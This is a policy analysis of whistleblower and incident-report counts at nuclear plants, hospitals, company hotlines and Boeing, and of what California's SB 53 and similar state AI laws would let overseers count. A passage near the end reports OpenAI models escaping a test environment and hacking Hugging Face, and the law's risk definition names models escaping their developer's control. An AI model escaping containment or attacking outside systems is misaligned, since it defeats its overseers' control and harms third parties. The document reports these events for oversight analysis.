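The department reviewed surveys at the Idaho National Laboratory, where 68 percent of employees took part in 2023. The laboratory's contractor promised anonymity and collected no names, but its own staff distributed the survey and analysed the answers. The reviewers thought some participants might have doubted the promise. Even a survey run by outsiders can make workers cautious if it asks for their department, job category, age and gender, as the Hanford survey did.

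Managers can also influence the answers. In 2010 the organisers asked senior managers at each site to announce the survey and encourage people to take part, which probably raised the response rate. A supervisor could easily go further and coach staff by mentioning that head office will be looking at the scores or that a bad result could delay a restart. Coached answers look the same as sincere ones, so a sudden improvement just before an important decision deserves some suspicion.

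Even sincere people rate themselves generously. In the 2010 survey, statements about the respondent's own responsibility for safety averaged 6.54 out of 7, and those scores were almost unrelated to plant performance. Answers about managers and colleagues varied more and were more useful.

The wording of survey questions also matters. At Salem and Hope Creek in 2003, 6 percent of workers said they could not take a concern to the employee concerns program without fear of retaliation, according to Lochbaum. But 15 to 20 percent did not consider the program a viable way to report a problem. Three outside teams concluded that the main problem was late and ineffective repairs, which had convinced many workers that management didn't care whether safety equipment worked. As at Davis-Besse, a survey only about fear of retaliation would have missed most of this.

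An overseer can follow a trend in survey answers only if the questions stay the same. The Idaho laboratory reworded 78 percent of its questions between 2021 and 2023, so the U.S. Department of Energy found it difficult to tell whether changes in the answers reflected the culture or the wording. Even a consistently worded survey may not measure safety culture well. In *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory report that a specialised safety culture scale failed to distinguish between groups at a plant that they expected to differ.

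Site averages leave out most of the variation in workers' answers. The statistics from the 2010 survey imply that differences between sites accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in workers' overall scores and about 2 percent of the variation in their willingness to raise concerns. The rest was among workers at the same site. Part of that reflects personality and mood, but some probably reflects workers' departments and supervisors.

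Operations staff made up about 16 percent of the sample, or seven people at an average site. If all seven had rated every statement one point lower, the site's average would have dropped by 0.15, only slightly more than the sampling error of about 0.12. A survey of this size could therefore easily have missed a chilled operations department like the one at Saint Lucie. Surveying the whole workforce and reporting results by department would make such a problem easier to detect, if enough people in each department responded.

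### What interviews add

An interviewer can ask why someone gave a low score, which supervisor the problem concerns and whether it is getting worse. The U.S. Department of Energy criticised the Idaho laboratory for never carrying out a site-wide assessment that combined its surveys with interviews, focus groups and observation of work. This omission mattered more because over half of the staff had been there for less than five years, so questions written for an older workforce might no longer fit. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture*, by Oak Ridge Associated Universities, describes six years of assessments that combined surveys with focus groups and interviews with managers.

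Interviews also have weaknesses. The interviewer knows who is speaking, a frightened worker may decline to take part, and a team that talks to the wrong department can be falsely reassured, as happened at Saint Lucie. It makes sense to survey everyone first, then interview in the departments with the worst answers and in a few chosen at random, to check whether the survey is missing something.

### The NRC's surveys of its own staff

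The NRC has surveyed its own employees for more than 20 years, and the results illustrate several of these problems. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) gives the answers to three similar questions from 2015. It reports that 77 percent of staff said it was safe to speak up at the agency, 68 percent said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 64 percent said people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal. The share who did not give the reassuring answer ranged from 23 to 36 percent, depending on the question.

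The next survey, in February 2020, had a response rate of 76 percent. Scores fell in all 12 categories comparable with 2015, and nine of the falls were statistically significant (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2020). The consultants who ran the survey pointed out that the agency had changed leaders and reorganised, which can lower morale whether or not safety suffers.

Answers also differed widely between groups within the agency. Senior and middle managers scored at least ten points above the agency average in every category but one, while non-supervisors were below average in all of them. Resident inspectors gave less favourable answers than other staff in 10 of 13 categories. An agency head who relied on conversations with senior colleagues would have thought staff views were much more favourable than they were.

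Procedures for handling differing views were among the categories that had declined least. But Lutz and Cole made those procedures one of five areas for reform when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank, held a workshop and interviews with current and former NRC people in 2025. The two results may not conflict, because the participants were not a random sample and five years had passed.

The NRC also surveyed the few employees who had filed formal dissents. When it released an internal study of reprisals in 2018, it blacked out these results to protect the respondents' anonymity. Lochbaum had obtained an uncensored copy and worked out from the percentages that nine people had probably answered in 2013. In 2016 every result was 0 or 100 percent, so there may have been only one respondent. Utility Dive reported that all of the 2016 responses described exclusion from work activities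 and being passed over for advancement. The agency told the outlet that the study was part of its efforts to build trust among the staff.

Lochbaum called the anonymity argument bogus because the survey had collected no names. But fewer than a dozen employees file such dissents in a year, and if every respondent gives the same answer, anyone known to have responded is no longer anonymous. The NRC therefore had some reason to be careful, though secrecy also spared it embarrassment. Companies that report survey results by department face the same problem when a department is small.

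## Reporting data from companies, hospitals and aviation

At US nuclear plants, more allegations were associated with worse answers on staff surveys. Figures from other industries tend to show the opposite pattern. English hospitals with more incident reports have staff who are somewhat more positive about reporting, and American companies whose employees make more use of internal hotlines face slightly fewer lawsuits. Most of these figures count reports that workers make through their employer's own systems, whereas the NRC, the nuclear regulator, counts concerns that reach it. This difference explains much of the conflict but not all of it, since both kinds of report rose sharply at Boeing in the same year.

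### Company hotlines

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two business school professors, studied the internal hotlines of more than 900 public companies and summarised the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). Workplace safety was one subject of the reports, along with financial reporting, harassment and other personnel matters, business integrity and theft. The researchers used three proxies for how actively employees used a hotline. These included the number of reports and, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, how much information employees gave, so the results don't reflect the number of reports alone.

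The table shows the changes associated with an increase in hotline use of one standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical company is from the average.

| | Following year | Following three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pending material lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total legal settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* reports that heavier hotline use also went with fewer government fines. These differences are too small to identify a badly run company from its hotline use. If a company with average use had 100 lawsuits pending, a similar company with use one standard deviation higher would have about 96 the next year.

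A well-run company might both attract more reports and get sued less, even if the reports do no good. Stubben and Welch mainly argue against a different explanation, that serious problems drive both reports and lawsuits. They point out that the two should then rise together, but they move in opposite directions. This is a good argument against the view that a busy hotline mostly reflects a troubled company, but it doesn't rule out good management as the common cause. Some of their other findings make that explanation more plausible. Companies that used hotlines heavily were older and more profitable, while companies with weak corporate governance, or with accounts that looked more heavily managed, used them less.

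The data came from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and so obviously benefits from the idea that heavy hotline use is a healthy sign. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report* (2026) calls internal reporting systems one of the clearest indicators of trust. It covers 2.37 million reports from organisations with about 77 million employees, or about 3 reports per 100 employees. Publicity for the 2018 study also claimed more than the researchers did. Security Magazine's *Research Shows Strong ROI for Whistleblower Hotline Use* (2018) said that more hotline use went with fewer reports to regulators, but Stubben and Welch's own summary says only that they found no evidence of more such reports.

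### Incident reports in English hospitals

Since 2003, hospitals in England's National Health Service (NHS) have passed their staff's incident reports to a national database. An incident is anything that harmed or could have harmed a patient. Most reports are routine, and about 70 percent of those from the first decade involved no harm.

*Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) covers all acute hospitals in England over 18 months. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better staff survey results on safety culture and better risk-management ratings from the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS. A smaller share of their reports concerned slips, trips and falls, which suggests their staff were also reporting less obvious incidents. Reporting rates had no apparent relationship with death rates.

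Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, returned to the question with a decade of data, almost 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital organisations. For their comparison between hospitals they used the 399,751 reports from 2011. The median hospital had 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. They correlated this rate with answers to the NHS staff survey:

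| Staff survey question | Correlation with reporting rate |
|---|---|
| The hospital encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| The hospital informs staff about incidents | 0.23 |
| Staff get feedback on changes made after reports | 0.20 |
| I reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 |
| The hospital treats reports confidentially | 0.17 |
| The hospital punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |
| I saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 (not significant) |

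The last row is the most relevant to interpreting a count. Hospitals' reporting rates were more closely related to whether staff felt encouraged to report than to how many staff had seen an incident. If the rates mainly reflected the number of problems staff noticed, they should have been clearly higher where more staff had seen an incident. All the correlations are weak, though, and the gap between 0.09 and 0.26 could be partly chance.

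Both studies found that higher reporting rates went with a better reporting climate, and neither found a link between reporting and deaths. In the 2015 study, the correlation between reporting rates and hospital death rates, adjusted for the mix of patients, was −0.01. According to Howell and colleagues, the earlier researchers had attributed the lack of a link to low reporting rates in the system's first years. By 2013 staff were filing more than a million reports a year, and there was still no link. Death rates may be a poor measure of safety, since other research has found them only weakly related to the share of deaths that were avoidable.

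According to the abstract of the 2015 paper, hospitals with more reporting had fewer negligence claims, but the paper's tables don't support this. The correlation between claims per bed and the overall reporting rate was −0.15, which is not significant, and the relationship was even weaker after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The only significant result was that hospitals with more reports of actual harm had more claims. Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may document harm more carefully when they expect a claim. More harm would also lead to both more reports of harm and more claims.

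Reports of serious events may generally reflect safety better than the total number of reports does. Hospitals with more doctors per bed had significantly fewer reports of harm, and hospitals with higher death rates had slightly more reports of deaths. The second relationship was only borderline significant, and staff recorded just 688 deaths in 2011, so these findings support counting serious reports separately but don't prove that the separate count reflects safety.

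The total number of reports is uninformative partly because staff report only a small share of what goes wrong. Howell and colleagues cite a review of patients' case notes which found that the reporting system had picked up only about 5 percent of the errors that harmed patients. If two hospitals make the same number of errors, but staff report 5 percent of them at one and 6 percent at the other, the second hospital will have a fifth more reports.

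The national trend has the same problem. The database received 66,931 reports from acute hospitals between 2003 and 2005 and more than a million in 2013 alone, but nobody thinks hospitals became that much more dangerous. The additional reports did not clearly make hospitals safer, either. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* cites several long-term studies that found little evidence of improvement.

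The hospital regulator was already using reporting rates to assess individual hospitals when Howell and colleagues recommended against it. Hutchinson and colleagues had earlier concluded that high rates were associated with a good safety culture. The two conclusions are compatible, because staff can report freely at a hospital that is bad at fixing the problems they report.

### Boeing after the door-plug accident

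On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit blew out of a Boeing 737-9 shortly after take-off. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing from that day to the end of May, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). That is about 28 times the monthly rate in 2023. Latin Times reports a total of more than 200 for 2024. If the total was close to 200, the monthly rate fell by more than half after May.

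Reports to Speak Up, Boeing's internal channel for safety and quality concerns, also rose. They increased by more than 500 percent in the first two months of 2024 compared with the same months of 2023, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024). Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) puts the increase for all of 2024 at 220 percent. Reports nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, according to the company's current web page, *Safety*. A Boeing vice president said that Speak Up received as many reports in January and February 2024 as in all of 2023, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Number of Boeing Workers Reporting Safety Concerns Skyrockets in 2024* (2024).

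Radical Compliance's *Boeing’s Report on Speakup Culture* points out that Boeing did not disclose the number of reports behind the 220 percent figure. But if the 2023 total is set at 100, the percentages are enough to work out roughly how reports rose.

| Period | Speak Up reports (2023 = 100) | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 8 |
| January and February 2024 | about 100 | 50 |
| March to December 2024 | about 220 | 22 |
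| 2025 | nearly 400 | up to 33 |

Reports spiked just after the accident, fell, and then rose again more slowly. Boeing attributes the increase to growing trust. The vice president had a simpler explanation for the spike, that the company kept encouraging people to report. Workers had also just seen a part come off one of their aircraft, and may have looked harder at their own work or taken old worries more seriously.

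The accident is a less convincing explanation for the rise in 2025. By then Boeing had trained nearly 160,000 employees to identify and report hazards. It had also redesigned Speak Up so that employees could track their reports, and it no longer assigned a report to the employee's direct manager. More production problems could also raise the count, but Boeing says its rework hours in the first quarter of 2026 were 25 percent better than a year earlier. If that figure is accurate, a real decline in quality is less likely.

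Some of the increase may be concerns that workers would previously have raised another way. An expert panel set up under a 2020 law had spent the year before the accident examining Boeing's safety culture through more than 250 interviews and seven surveys. Its February 2024 report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, found that employees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to take safety issues to their managers, who did not consistently enter them in the company's safety system. Some managers who decided pay and promotions could also end up investigating reports from their own staff, which made some employees hesitate to report at all.

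Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers at first took 90 of every 100 concerns to a manager and 10 to Speak Up. If they then took 68 to a manager and 32 to Speak Up, Speak Up reports would rise by 220 percent even though workers had noticed and raised no more problems than before. The panel recommended that Boeing document and track concerns that workers raise informally with managers. This is good advice, but following it could also raise the official count without any increase in the concerns workers raise. FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations.

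The number of reports to the FAA is also hard to interpret. The agency put more inspectors into Boeing's factories and had them talk to more employees. Its head, Whitaker (2024), told a Senate subcommittee in *FAA Oversight of Boeing's Broken Safety Culture* that he strongly encouraged anyone with safety concerns to use the agency's hotline. A regulator that advertises its hotline after a scandal should expect more calls, regardless of conditions inside the company.

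Reports about Boeing to the FAA rose at least 18-fold from 2023 to 2024, while reports to Boeing's internal Speak Up program roughly tripled. The ratio of external to internal reports therefore grew more than fivefold, but it started from only 11 external reports, a count that may have been misleadingly low. The increase is therefore weaker evidence than usual that workers were losing faith in the company. Boeing has about 178,000 employees, so 11 reports is about 0.006 per 100, compared with about 0.5 allegations per 100 workers at Palisades in 2025. This comparison is rough, because many Boeing employees don't work on commercial aircraft and the NRC counts almost any concern as an allegation. Still, the FAA received very few reports in the same year that a panel of outsiders was hearing about distrust and fear of retaliation. As at Davis-Besse, the low external count gave no warning of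 these problems.

Workers may have seen little point in calling the FAA. The Seattle Times found that more than 90 percent of safety complaints to the agency from 2020 through 2023 ended without a finding of a violation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Report Details FAA's "Overwhelmed System" for Airline Safety Whistleblowers*. There were 728 whistleblower complaints in that period. AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints* describes them as complaints about Boeing, which is hard to reconcile with 11 reports about the company in 2023. It adds that the FAA disputes parts of the analysis and says it investigates more complaints than the newspaper claimed.

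The best evidence that things improved at Boeing is a survey of one group, the employees whom the FAA authorises to approve designs and carry out inspections on its behalf. An outside company, which Boeing hired and the FAA oversaw, asked them whether they had experienced interference with this work in the past 12 months. The share who said yes fell from 13.9 percent in 2022 to 12.1 percent in 2023 and 8.9 percent in 2024. About two-thirds of the roughly 900 people surveyed responded in 2024. The fall since 2022 is probably too large to be chance, but it began before the accident, and these employees have protections that an ordinary mechanic lacks.

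### Does it matter who receives the report?

Studies of companies that workers have reported to the authorities give results closer to the nuclear ones. *Whistleblowing Allegations, Audit Fees, and Internal Control Deficiencies* (Kuang, Lee and Qin, 2021) found that such companies paid significantly higher audit fees whether or not the allegations had substance. Auditors were more likely to judge a company's internal controls inadequate when an allegation was substantiated. Among companies already facing enforcement over their accounts, those with a whistleblower involved were 8.5 percent more likely to receive a financial penalty, according to ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017). This may be because whistleblowers report worse offences or because they supply better evidence.

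Companies can also improve after an external report. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) compared companies facing whistleblower allegations with similar companies and found that misreporting fell for at least two years after the allegations. An overseer who continues to count an external report against a company may therefore be misjudging the company by the following year.

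Not all the evidence fits the simple account suggested so far, in which internal reports are a good sign and external reports a bad one. If workers went outside mainly because the internal channel had failed them, companies with busier hotlines should also have had fewer external reports, but Stubben and Welch found no such association. Internal and external reports rose together at Boeing in 2024, as they did at Saint Lucie and Quad Cities. A frightening event, a burst of publicity or a real increase in problems can increase both.

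The hospital data also complicate the distinction between internal and external reports, because those reports go into a national database that the regulator uses, yet they follow the same pattern as internal ones. Whether a worker had to go around management to make the report probably matters more than where it ends up. A nurse who fills in the usual form after a medication error is doing what the hospital asks of her, while an operator who phones the NRC has usually decided that the plant's own channels are useless or unsafe.

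Another difference is that the hotline and hospital studies compare many organisations, whereas the Boeing figures follow one organisation through a crisis. A hospital with more reports than its peers probably has staff who are more willing to report. If a company's reports triple in a year, something has happened there, and finding out what takes interviews or a survey. The encouraging results from hospitals and hotlines are therefore little help in interpreting a sudden jump, even when all the reports are internal.

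The studies also measured different outcomes. Stubben and Welch looked at lawsuits, the hospital researchers at deaths and claims, and the nuclear researchers at shutdowns and inspection findings, so some of the disagreement may be unrelated to who received the reports. A proper test would need counts of internal and external reports for the same organisations, and an outcome, such as equipment failures, that comes to light whether or not anyone reports it. US nuclear plants generate all three, but the companies keep the internal counts in their own files.

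## What California's SB 53 would let an overseer count

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to run an anonymous internal channel for serious safety concerns, and certain employees may take the same concerns to California's Attorney General. Directors see the internal reports every quarter, but the company doesn't have to tell the state how many there are. From 2027 the Attorney General must produce a yearly summary of some of the external reports, which could be a single figure for the whole industry. The NRC's screening rule needs a count for each site, so nobody could apply it to an industry-wide figure. The Attorney General could apply it to the original reports, but with so few companies, a single report would often change the result.

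### Who can report what

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are those that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives the most protection to covered employees, who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents."

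A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety even if the company has broken no law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things:

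- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user.

Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. SB 53 gave AI developers new legal duties, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that every employee may now report a breach of them. Developers must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish.

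Suppose a large developer's framework promises a bioweapon risk test before each release, and the company skips it. Any of its employees in California may report this to the government without showing that 50 people might die. If the framework never promised the test, the law protects only covered employees who report the omission, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe that it creates a danger on that scale. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* is therefore too harsh about violations, though its criticism is fairer for dangers that break no rule.

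Covered employees may take their concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. According to Tech Policy Press' *California’s new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, it is unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It is almost certainly California's, because the law lists federal authorities separately and requires the Attorney General to send an annual report to the state Legislature. The law does not specify whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, a question also raised in the article.

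### The anonymous internal channel

Only large frontier developers have to provide this channel. It works as follows.

1. A covered employee sends the company an anonymous report. The employee only has to believe in good faith that the information indicates a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's transparency rules.
2. Each month the company updates the employee on its investigation and on what it has done in response. It therefore needs a way to write back to someone whose name it doesn't know.
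3. At least once a quarter, the company shares the reports and its responses with its officers and directors.
4. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share the material with that person.

The monthly updates may reduce the apathy that keeps some workers quiet. The quarterly step makes it harder for middle managers to hide a concern. It also gives directors a dated record they could use to track the number of reports and how long each one stays open.

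The exception for accused officers offers limited protection because it removes the company's duty to share a report with them but does not forbid sharing it. A chief executive who stops receiving the quarterly material could also guess that a report accuses them.

Employees take some legal risk by using the channel. They need only good faith to send a report, but SB 53 protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation is real. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliated. The law does not forbid a company from trying to identify who sent a report, and the company will have fewer people to suspect if it opens the channel only to covered employees.

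SB 53's internal reporting channel would produce much the same data as a nuclear plant's employee concerns program. But NRC inspectors can read that program's records, while SB 53 has no provision for sending the internal reports, or even their number, to the state.

### What reaches the state

A covered employee can contact the Attorney General through an existing whistleblower hotline, and the Attorney General must refer calls to other authorities, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of the bill. The Attorney General may also pass covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies, after considering risks such as the exposure of trade secrets. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request.

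The public is more likely to learn something from the annual report. It must contain "anonymized and aggregated information about reports from covered employees" that the Attorney General has reviewed since the previous one. Several kinds of report could be missing:

- **Reports from other employees.** An engineer outside the covered group may report a broken safety promise, but the Attorney General doesn't have to include that report. An anonymous caller may be impossible to classify.
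- **Reports to other bodies.** The summary does not have to cover anything that employees send to a federal authority or another state agency.
- **Reports that the Attorney General has not reviewed.** A hotline call that staff refer elsewhere might never enter the total.

The law does not require a breakdown by company, the number of retaliation complaints, or the share of reports that turned out to be true. The Attorney General must also leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. That would be a good reason to withhold a breakdown by company, as the NRC does for small employers.

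The Attorney General's duty to report applies "beginning January 1, 2027." Another provision requires a different department to report "on or before" that date, and this difference in wording may leave the Attorney General free to publish later in 2027. In early December 2026 there seemed to be no published figures or guidance on these reports.

*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), describes the office's separate portal. Developers use it to report critical safety incidents and to submit summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Members of the public can also report incidents there, so a worried contractor could use it, but SB 53 would not protect the contractor from losing the work. From 2027, the office must produce its own annual summary, which covers incidents rather than staff concerns.

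### How this differs from the NRC's data

| | NRC | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose reports the overseer counts | Employees, contractors and anonymous callers, when screening a site | Covered employees |
| What they may report | Any alleged impropriety or inadequacy in regulated work | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's transparency rules |
| Who receives the reports | One agency | The Attorney General or any federal authority |
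| What the public sees | Monthly tables by reactor site | Probably a yearly summary for all developers together |
| Workforce figure | Number of reactors and rough staffing bands | None |
| Internal reports | Inspectors can read them | Officers and directors receive them |
| Follow-up | Resident inspectors, interviews and focus groups | No inspections or interviews in the law |

The missing workforce figure matters because nobody outside the companies knows how many employees are covered. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the definition could cover a few members of a safety team or a substantial share of the staff, including everyone who works on information security. Three reports in a year would be 6 per 100 covered employees if the company had 50 of them, but 0.3 per 100 if it had 1,000.

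The companies should know how many covered employees they have. SB 53 requires them to notify these employees of their rights, and one way to comply is to send each of them a written notice every year and make sure they acknowledge it. A company that does this must have a list of its covered employees. The Attorney General could ask how many people are on the list, although the law does not oblige the company to answer.

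Following up on reports would be harder for California, because SB 53 gives it no resident inspectors and no routine way to question a developer's staff. At Saint Lucie, it was interviews more than the count that revealed operators were afraid. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for breaking the law's transparency rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But according to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken the law, and the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. A lawsuit is also a poor substitute for an informal question, because it gives managers much more reason to discourage reports.

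### Trying the NRC's rule on AI developers

The NRC flags a site when its count exceeds a multiple (at least 2.25) of the median. To do the same for AI developers, the Attorney General would first have to sort the reports by company.

It is unclear how many companies SB 53 would cover. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and considered only OpenAI large. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, names OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers covered by California, New York, Illinois or EU rules. The number could also change if the law's definitions are updated, and California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to do so. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of companies among the decisions that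 will shape the system for years.

The rule can never flag anything if there are only one or two companies. With one company, its own count is the median. With two, the median is halfway between their counts, so the higher count can never be more than twice the median.

The rule works in principle with six companies, but it is very unstable. The table uses invented counts and the multiple of 2.25. It shows the result with and without the companies that had no reports, because the NRC's published median appears to leave out sites with no reports.

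| Reports at six companies | Median, all companies | Flagged | Median, without zeros | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 4 | 0.5 | The company with 4 | 1 | The company with 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 | 0 | Both companies with any reports | 2.5 | None |

The rows differ only in that one company had a single report in the first and none in the second. That is enough to flag an extra company or to clear the one with four reports, depending on how the Attorney General treats zeros. The result also depends on the multiple. The NRC uses 4.5 for sites with more than 1,000 people, and at that multiple the company with four reports would not be flagged in the first row if the median left out zeros. Whether a developer falls in that size band could depend on whether one counts all its staff or only its covered employees.

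A fixed trigger would at least be steadier. Suppose that six companies each average half a report a year and that reports arrive independently. At least one of them would receive two or more reports by chance in about 43 percent of years, and three or more in about 8 percent. A trigger of three would therefore cause few false alarms, but it would miss most real changes. A company whose average tripled would receive three or more reports in only about one year in five.

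Adding up several years of counts would help a little, but it would delay any warning. The law has been in force for less than a year, so an overseer also has no earlier record to compare with.

### What a year without reports would mean

If a developer had 200 covered employees and they reported at the rate of workers at Palisades in 2025, about 0.5 reports per 100 workers a year, the state would receive about one report a year. But the NRC accepts almost any concern, while SB 53 sets a high bar. If one in ten of those concerns met it, the state would receive an average of one report every ten years. The workforce size and the one-in-ten share are guesses, but they show how few reports an overseer might have to count.

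| Invented company | Average reports a year | Chance of none in one year | Chance of none in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.1 | 90% | 61% |
| Twice as many serious problems | 0.2 | 82% | 37% |
| Staff almost silenced | 0.01 | 99% | 95% |

All three companies would probably have no reports in a given year, so zero reports would be weak evidence of fear and even weaker evidence that all was well. If an overseer initially thought a company was equally likely to be healthy or silenced, a year without reports should raise the probability that it was silenced from 50 to only 52 percent. Five such years would raise it to 61 percent.

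Employees also have reasons to hesitate that are unrelated to their managers. METR suggests that they consult a lawyer before contacting the authorities or even using an internal channel, and it lists organisations that can help them find one or pay the fees. This is sensible advice because the law is complicated, but a nuclear worker can just phone the NRC. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* describes a survey in which none of the AI lab employees who responded was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Those who chose to answer may not be typical, but if many of their colleagues share that view, the Attorney General could receive no reports even from a company where staff speak freely to their managers.

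One report would be much more informative than none, because a covered employee who contacted the Attorney General would probably have thought hard about whether the danger was serious enough, and might have taken legal advice. Investigating that report would make more sense than waiting to see whether the total became unusual.

### Criticisms of the law

An expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, according to San Francisco Public Press. Amendments to SB 53 removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to a California Assembly analysis. San Francisco Public Press reports that the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, made or accepted changes in the final weeks that narrowed who qualified and what they could report.

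Leaving out contractors affects the data as well as the contractors themselves, because an overseer of AI developers would hear less from a group that may see serious problems first. The Institute for Law & AI writes that AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). At the Saint Lucie nuclear plant, contractors made about a fifth of the onsite allegations in 2024. The institute thinks a court might treat some full-time, long-term contractors as employees, but few people would want to rely on that before making a report.

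The institute also criticises the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, because nobody can estimate the harm from a new kind of AI failure that precisely. It calls the threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers a danger to even one person. The definition also excludes any cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large. Employees who misjudge these limits may lose their protection, so some will probably keep quiet about concerns that qualify.

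Another criticism is that the fine for retaliation is small, at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large. But a company that retaliates could lose much more in a lawsuit. The employee has to show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Courts can award legal fees and issue temporary orders against the company. When deciding whether to issue an order, they must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees.

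The best defence of the law is that all employees may report violations and large developers must keep their boards informed, both of which make it harder for a company to ignore a problem. These provisions add little to the public data, however, because the Attorney General's summary may leave out reports from the wider group of employees, and the boards' information stays inside the companies.

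### Proposed changes, and laws elsewhere

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Since OpenAI had no duty to report the hack, an ordinary employee could not have called it a violation if the company had kept the hack secret. A covered employee who reported the hack might have been protected, because the law lists autonomous cyberattacks as one route to catastrophe, but the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe the danger was catastrophic in scale.

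OpenAI itself disclosed the hack and in August asked California to amend the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor models still in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would indirectly widen whistleblower protection, because any employee could then report a failure to monitor. It would change the official count less, because the count would still have to include only covered employees. No 2026 proposal to change the whistleblower provisions themselves seems to be public.

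Illinois has passed a similar law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws describe an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors, in almost the same words, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the Illinois channel as going beyond California's. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does add the state's emergency management agency to the places where covered employees may report. It also requires the agency to publish a list of the large developers registered with it, so an overseer would know how many companies there are to compare.

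The Illinois law provides less information about employee reports. Its annual public report, due from 2029, must cover safety incidents but not employee concerns. From 2028 large developers must hire independent auditors to review their safety frameworks and published risk reports, but the audit need not cover the whistleblower channel. The law also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports under section 30 from freedom of information requests, but the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. The reports are therefore arguably open to the public, although other exemptions might apply.

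New York's law on frontier AI also takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature removed a section of the original version that protected employees, including contractors, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Employees there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

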